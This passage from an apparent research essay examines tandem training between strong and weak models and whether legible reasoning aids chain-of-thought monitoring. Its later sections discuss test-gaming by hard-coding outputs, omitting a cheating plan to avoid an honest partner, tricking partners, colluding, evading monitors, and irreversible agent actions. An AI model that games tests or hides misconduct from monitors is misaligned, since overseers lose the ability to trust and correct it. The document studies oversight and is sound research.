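Li and Goyal tested whether ten models could build on reasoning that was beyond them. They gave each model problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts, along with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, no model had a success rate above 9.2%. Each did better on its own set of hard problems, but the best rate was only 35.0%. These results show that a correct opening can help very little when a model lacks the skill to finish. Tandem training might improve on this, since the stronger models had not been trained to write for a weaker partner.

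### Strong models can be poor partners and teachers

Joint work can be difficult even for equally skilled partners. *The Collaboration Gap*, the maze study that Jiao and colleagues cite for the communication tax, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each partner saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. As a control, a single model received both maps. Most models could use the two maps when working alone, but nearly all did significantly worse when paired with an identical copy.

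Many of the failures began with a misunderstanding about the map. In one conversation, a copy of Grok-3 gave coordinates as row and column, and another copy read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the copies didn't notice the mismatch right away. A stronger model can make this mistake too, and solving more mazes by itself gives it no practice at avoiding it.

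The order in which the models worked also mattered. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weak model then took its place, the weak pair did substantially better, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so couldn't have given them the route. When two weak models started and o3 replaced one of them, it helped less the later it took over. This gives reason to doubt that a strong senior can always rescue a solution, and suggests that some handoffs matter more than others.

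Strong models can also write poor training material for small ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained student models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared long solutions that included much checking and reconsidering to short ones, and a large teacher's solutions to a small teacher's. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for four of the ten students.

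| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The smallest student learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher, while the larger students learned more from long solutions and from the large teacher. A mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone. Training changed the students' weights, so this is only indirect evidence about handoffs.

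Results were more mixed in a test closer to a handoff, in which Roytburg and colleagues had two small models continue partial solutions by 12 reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, and its 70% accuracy was among the next highest. A strong model's reasoning can therefore help a much weaker model, but it doesn't always.

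### Changing the handoffs

When the gap is wide, the junior can be given fewer turns. If its share fell from one half to one tenth, the 100 junior turns in the earlier calculation would become 20. With e at 5% and no repairs, joint success would rise from 0.6% to 36%, and the senior could learn again. But in the shorthand example, the plain step's lead would fall from 25 points to one. Making the junior's turns fewer but longer wouldn't help by itself, because the junior would still write as much text and have as many chances to go wrong.

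Both language-model studies chose between the senior and junior models with equal probability, and neither reports what happens when the junior is chosen less often. The nearest tested alternative is Lee and colleagues' transfer reward, which uses a single handoff, but the models receiving the handoff were not vastly weaker than the models being trained.

Another response is to train the senior with a series of juniors, starting with one only slightly weaker than itself and moving to weaker ones as the joint solutions improve. West and colleagues suggest something similar, in which software prioritizes juniors that expose the senior's failures and gradually retires those the senior has mastered. Nobody has tested this in tandem training. The senior might forget how to work with one junior as it adapts to the next, and if the last junior is still much more capable than a person, people may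 not be able to follow the senior's reasoning.

A third possibility, also untested, is a schedule that adapts to each problem. *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing training problems, selects those with uncertain outcomes before spending computation on rollouts. A tandem version could instead adjust the junior's share until about half the joint solutions succeeded. With e at 5% and no repairs, the junior would take 13 or 14 turns. If the senior learned to write steps that lowered e to 1%, the junior could take 69.

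This schedule can fail if the senior's writing becomes harder to follow. Joint solutions would then fail more often, so the software would give the junior fewer turns, and clear writing would matter less. The success rate would stay near half while tandem training slowly turned back into ordinary RLVR. Researchers would need to set a minimum share of turns for the junior and test every senior on the same fixed schedule.

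### Mistakes that can't be undone

West and colleagues mention computer use as a setting where people and AI agents might hand control back and forth. The chess, GSM8K and TRLVR studies don't cover such tasks. Besides reading the agent's text, its partner would have to take over a half-finished job, with files the agent had changed and programs it had left running. Clear notes wouldn't be enough if they didn't match what was on the computer.

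Some of the junior's mistakes also can't be repaired. The senior can correct a 16 that should be a 14 in the next sentence, but it may be unable to recover a file after the junior deletes the only copy, or a payment the junior sends to the wrong account. Suppose that one junior turn in 1,000 causes irreversible damage and the senior repairs every other mistake. The pair would succeed about 90% of the time over 100 junior turns, but only about 37% over 1,000.

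Training could take place in a simulated computer that resets after each rollout, so no real files would be at risk, though an irreversible mistake would still count as a failure within the rollout. Developers could also stop the junior from taking dangerous actions, but then the senior would never have to make those actions easy to follow, and they may be the ones a person most needs to understand. It might be safer for the junior to propose such an action and for the software to score the proposal without carrying it out. That would require a way to judge individual actions. Tandem training on mathematics doesn't need one because it checks only the final answer.

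### Nothing on the page to hand over

At a handoff, the junior receives only what the senior has written, so if the senior works out most of a solution internally and writes down just the result, the junior can't take over the missing steps. The reward may not discourage this, because a junior that can't solve the problem may contribute most by agreeing with an answer the senior states early. To catch this, Roytburg and colleagues also measure whether a weak reader's chances of success improve throughout a solution or all at once.

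In 2025, models still needed written reasoning for some long tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn without it, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, completed more than 100. But the test used one simple task and models that are now old, and Pachocki has since warned that newer models can do more without written reasoning.

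Models can also exchange information without words. Jiao and colleagues point to methods that pass on a model's internal activations, or its stored record of the text so far, instead of a written message. This might let a second model continue work that never appeared as text, so a person would have nothing to read.

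## Does reasoning that can be followed make a model easier to oversee?

A partner has to finish a model's work, while an overseer has to notice honest mistakes in it or misconduct, such as cheating on a task. West and colleagues expect text that a partner can follow to suit an overseer too, and describe tandem training as a route to AI systems that stay "auditable by weaker agents". But neither they nor Jiao and colleagues tested whether a monitor catches more problems when it reads the reasoning of a tandem-trained senior.

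### What a successful handoff proves

The four explanations that Jiao and colleagues give for a pair's success might look like this on Julie's salad problem:

- Information uptake: the senior writes that the lettuce cost 14 dollars in all, and the junior divides 14 by 2.
- Division of labor: the senior works out that there are 4 pounds of green lettuce, the junior goes back to the question and finds that there are 3 pounds of red, and one of them adds the two.
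- Error correction: the junior writes that 8 + 6 = 16, and the senior changes it to 14 in the next sentence.
- Partly independent reasoning: the senior writes "g4 r3", which means nothing to the junior, so the junior starts again from the prices.

All four earn a reward of 1 and count as successes in handoff accuracy. Only information uptake requires the junior to follow the senior's reasoning.

Researchers could tell some of these apart by editing the senior's text just before the junior takes over. If they changed the 14 to 16 and the junior answered 8, the junior must have relied on the senior's figure. But it would also have accepted a wrong number without comment, so the clearest sign that a partner has taken in the text would also be a failure of oversight.

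### Why it might help an overseer

The junior is given only the question and the text so far, so the text must include anything the junior needs but can't work out. A senior that skips a step the junior can't fill in will lose reward. West and colleagues consider this a stricter test than asking a weaker reader to interpret a finished solution, because the junior has to act on what it reads.

This could matter for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why such monitoring can work.

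Language models sometimes have to write down their reasoning, which lets a monitor read it. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last won't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also often write down their reasoning when they don't need to. A monitor can rely more on reasoning the model has to write down, but fewer tasks require it as models learn to do more in each pass.

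Tandem training could partly make up for that. A strong senior may compute the answer, 7, before writing anything, but it still gains by writing down the 14 if the junior needs it. How much reasoning the senior writes would then depend on the junior's limits instead of its own. If the senior still wrote out such steps when working alone, a monitor would have more to read.

### Why it might not

The program that scores a tandem rollout checks only the final answer. Suppose the senior writes that the lettuce cost 16 dollars, subtracts 2 dollars for a discount that the question never mentions, and gets 14. The junior divides by 2, and the pair gets full reward. The program doesn't penalize a false step if the final answer is right, and the junior may find it easier to continue from a confident false step than from an admission of doubt.

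The junior is also a cooperative partner that isn't looking for mistakes, unlike the verifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained against a sneaky prover.

A partner and an overseer may also need different information. To continue a task, the partner needs to know what to do next, but it may not need to know why. For example, a model asked to write a program might find that the tests check only one input, for which the correct output is 7. A partner needs only the line "print 7" to finish. An overseer would need to know that the program fails on other inputs and that the model wrote it that way to pass the tests.

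The habit of writing every step may also fade once the senior works alone, especially on tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

West and colleagues warn that text that is easy to continue could also be more persuasive or help AI systems collude. They recommend verifiers, audits and constraints that keep the text in human language. The concern is reasonable, because learning what a weaker reader can follow may also teach a model what that reader will accept. The chess seniors, for example, gained some of their advantage by tricking the opposing junior.

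### Weak readers and weak monitors

Roytburg and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether the two abilities go together. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics from MATH, logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school admission test), and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They then cut traces off at three-sentence intervals and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut.

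Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all cuts. If a small model succeeded 20% of the time after a quarter of a trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the average would be 55%. The real calculation uses 50 cuts. On MATH, transfer utility was 60.0% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 34.7% for GPT-OSS-120B.

A trace could score well just by giving the answer in its first sentence. A second measure therefore records where in each trace the small model first gets the answer right, and how evenly those points are spread:

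evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

Here h(x) is the share of traces in which the first success comes at point x. The evenness is 0 if the first success always comes at the same point, about 0.18 if half come at one point and half at another, and 1 if they are spread equally over all 50 points. Models with higher transfer utility tended to have lower evenness (correlation −0.51). But when Roytburg and colleagues removed every cut that came after the answer appeared, the ranking by transfer utility stayed much the same.

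Correcting for trace length barely changed the negative correlation between accuracy and transfer utility, from −0.39 to −0.37. These are rank correlations, which compare only how the two measures order the models. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

Roytburg and colleagues then used small models as monitors. Each monitor read a problem and a complete trace, and answered yes or no to whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces came from the models themselves, on problems that most of them had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the others by inserting a mistake into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

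A monitor can fail by raising false alarms or by missing mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the monitor flags. If a monitor flags 100 traces, 90 of which are wrong, and misses another 30 wrong ones, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. The table shows how transfer utility correlated with precision and recall when Phi-3-Mini was the monitor.

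| Questions | Source of mistakes | Precision | Precision, corrected for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| MATH | Models' own | +0.87 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| LSAT | Inserted | +0.82 | +0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT | Models' own | +0.66 | +0.45 | +0.59 |
| GPQA | Inserted | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA | Models' own | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

On MATH, the monitor raised fewer false alarms for the models whose partial traces helped weak readers most. The link held partly on the LSAT puzzles. On GPQA, it disappeared after the correction for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck a sum or a logical step from the text, but not a scientific fact it never learned.

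With only 11 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The corrected correlation of 0.48 for the models' own mistakes on MATH is therefore not significant. A high rank correlation can also reflect small differences between models. The correlation for inserted mistakes is 0.90, but the monitor's precision ranged only from 86% to 100%, so it gave few false alarms with any of the models.

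For safety, recall often matters more than precision, because a missed mistake gets through. Recall could vary widely between the models being monitored. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's own mistakes on MATH and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But recall was less consistently linked to transfer utility than precision was. With OLMo-3-7B, a larger monitor, the correlation on MATH was strong for inserted mistakes (+0.84) and almost absent for the models' own (+0.14). With Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest monitor, the correlation for inserted mistakes was −0.75, but that monitor did worse than guessing.

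One result is encouraging for weak oversight in general because it shows that a model can usefully check work it could rarely have produced. Phi-3-Mini could solve only about 21% of the MATH problems alone, but when it monitored traces for inserted mistakes, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on wrong and correct traces) was 86.5%.

### Why the link is only a correlation

Roytburg and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any to have higher transfer utility. They say their results don't show that raising it would make a model easier to monitor.

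A third property could make reasoning both easier for a reader to continue and easier for a monitor to check. If that property is writing out every sum, training for one would probably help the other. But the model might instead be writing in a style that Phi-3-Mini happens to handle well, which could help Phi-3-Mini in both roles even if the model wrote out no more of its reasoning.

Reasoning that others can follow goes with easier oversight among models that weren't trained to produce it, but training can also break that link. Lee and colleagues trained a model with a transfer reward, which is close to transfer utility. If the model learned to state its answer early, a monitor would have less to check, but they didn't measure how well anyone could monitor it.

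The monitors also checked only for wrong reasoning. A model can cheat using only valid steps, so a monitor that is good at finding mistakes in mathematics may still be poor at finding misconduct.

### Readable, complete, faithful

A direct test of faithfulness would compare a model's text with the process that produced its answer, but nobody can yet read that process well enough. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures two visible properties of the text that a monitor needs. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each from 0 to 4.

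They checked these scores by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or switching languages every few words lowered legibility, and deleting an important step lowered coverage. They then scored five models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. They chose hard questions because a model may not need its chain of thought on an easy one, and the text may then be an explanation made up afterwards.

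| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B has nearly perfect legibility here, yet it ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests that a strong model's judgment that people could follow a text is poor evidence that a weak model can use it. Tandem training is meant to make reasoning usable by the weak model. It might raise coverage, since the junior needs the steps that would otherwise be missing, but the scores are already so close to 100% that they could rise only slightly.

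More coverage wouldn't necessarily bring more faithfulness. A senior may write "8 + 6 = 14" only because its junior partner needs to compute from it during a tandem rollout. When the senior later works alone, the same line may explain its answer without helping to produce it. The senior's own answer may therefore depend least on the text that tandem training adds.

Emmons and colleagues stress that their scores measure models' default behavior, not how models behave when they try to avoid detection. The models they tested are also at least a generation old.

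### What changed with Astra

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, however, found "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the model card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes the definition used in the tests, under which a decrease means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior.

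The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, some of which gave the model no reason to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to do so. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore be harder to monitor without behaving worse, but OpenAI then has less evidence about behavior that its tests didn't cover.

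Tandem training is only partly relevant to oversight. If a model's chain of thought omits the one sentence that would reveal its misbehavior, the training would encourage the model to include that sentence only if the junior model couldn't finish the task without it.

Changes in architecture could reduce how much of a model's reasoning is written out, which would leave less for tandem training to act on. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning.

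### Is tandem training pressure on the chain of thought?

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers may have to intervene in training to keep reasoning monitorable, or train a second model to translate it. Tandem training looks like a candidate for the first approach. But Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues' 2025 work on monitoring reasoning models, warn that directly shaping the chain of thought, for example by rewarding a certain style, may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. A model that loses reward for writing that it plans to cheat may stop mentioning the plan but still cheat.

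There is a good argument that tandem training is safe from this. No one scores the senior's text, and no monitor takes part in training, so a senior that states a bad plan isn't penalized for the statement itself. On this view, the method puts no more pressure on the chain of thought than ordinary RLVR does, since both reward only the answer.

The opposite argument is that tandem training makes the chain of thought partly a message to the junior. Ordinary RLVR rewards a sentence for helping the model that wrote it, while tandem training also rewards it for its effect on the junior.

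The programming task with the weak tests shows how this could go wrong. The senior can announce the shortcut ("the tests check only one input, so print 7") or begin the same program without explanation. One possible junior continues whatever it reads. Another has learned not to cheat, and often starts an honest solution when it sees the announcement, which is harder and may fail. These invented figures give the chance of passing the tests:

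| Senior's text | Senior continues | Compliant junior continues | Honest junior continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Takes it silently | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the senior and junior are equally likely to continue, announcing the shortcut succeeds 92.5% of the time with the compliant junior, against 82.5% for silence, so training would favor openness about the cheating. With the honest junior, announcing succeeds only 67.5% of the time and silence still succeeds 82.5%, so training would favor silence. The honest junior acts as an unintended monitor, and would also make cheating less rewarding overall. An honest solution that passed more than 82.5% of the time would then beat both announced and silent cheating.

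So tandem training seems to put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning, though not the direct pressure that Korbak and colleagues describe. The direction of the pressure depends on the junior. Korbak and colleagues list several indirect pressures, such as rewarding a model's final output for pleasing people when the same weights also produce its reasoning, and say that researchers don't yet know how much pressure of either kind is tolerable. The mathematics experiments can't settle the matter, because they gave the senior little opportunity for misconduct.

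Both language-model studies also used models that write out their solutions without a separate stage of private reasoning. If a model does reason privately first, developers could hand off to the weaker partner only during the final explanation. That would put less training pressure on the private reasoning, which monitors rely on, though training the explanation could still affect it because the same weights produce both. It would also remove most of the reason to hope that tandem training makes the private reasoning more complete.

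### The monitor test

Researchers could test the claim about oversight by giving the same monitor the work of a GRPO senior and a tandem senior, each writing alone. The monitor should come from another model family, so that it doesn't share the junior's habits, and it should get no further training on either senior's text. Jiao and colleagues compared their seniors on accuracy, handoffs and predictability, but didn't run this kind of test.

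The part about honest mistakes would take little new work, because Jiao and colleagues' seniors, working alone, each wrote eight solutions to each of 1,064 problems, which would supply thousands of wrong ones. Researchers would choose correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, match them for length, and compare the monitor's misses and false alarms. They would also insert the same mistakes into correct solutions by both seniors, because a more accurate senior's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the monitor caught 70% of one senior's mistakes and 75% of the other's, about 1,250 wrong solutions from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the solutions were independent.

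The existing data are only weak evidence that reasoning a weaker model can follow makes a model easier to oversee. Correct solutions were slightly more predictable to the junior model than wrong ones, but the difference is far too small to use for monitoring.

Studying misconduct would require new training runs on tasks where cheating is possible. Both seniors could train on programming tasks whose tests have known gaps, and a hidden set of thorough tests would identify which solutions were shortcuts. One monitor would read the reasoning and the program, and another only the program. Comparing how well they detect shortcuts would show how much the reasoning adds. Researchers should repeat the tandem run with a junior that goes along with shortcuts and with one that resists them, since the first could make the senior more likely to take shortcuts and the second less likely.

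They would also have to count how often each senior cheats. Suppose the GRPO senior cheated on 10% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of those cases, while the tandem senior cheated on 4% and the monitor caught 60%. The tandem senior would be harder to monitor, but it would cheat undetected on 1.6% of tasks, compared with 2% for the GRPO senior.
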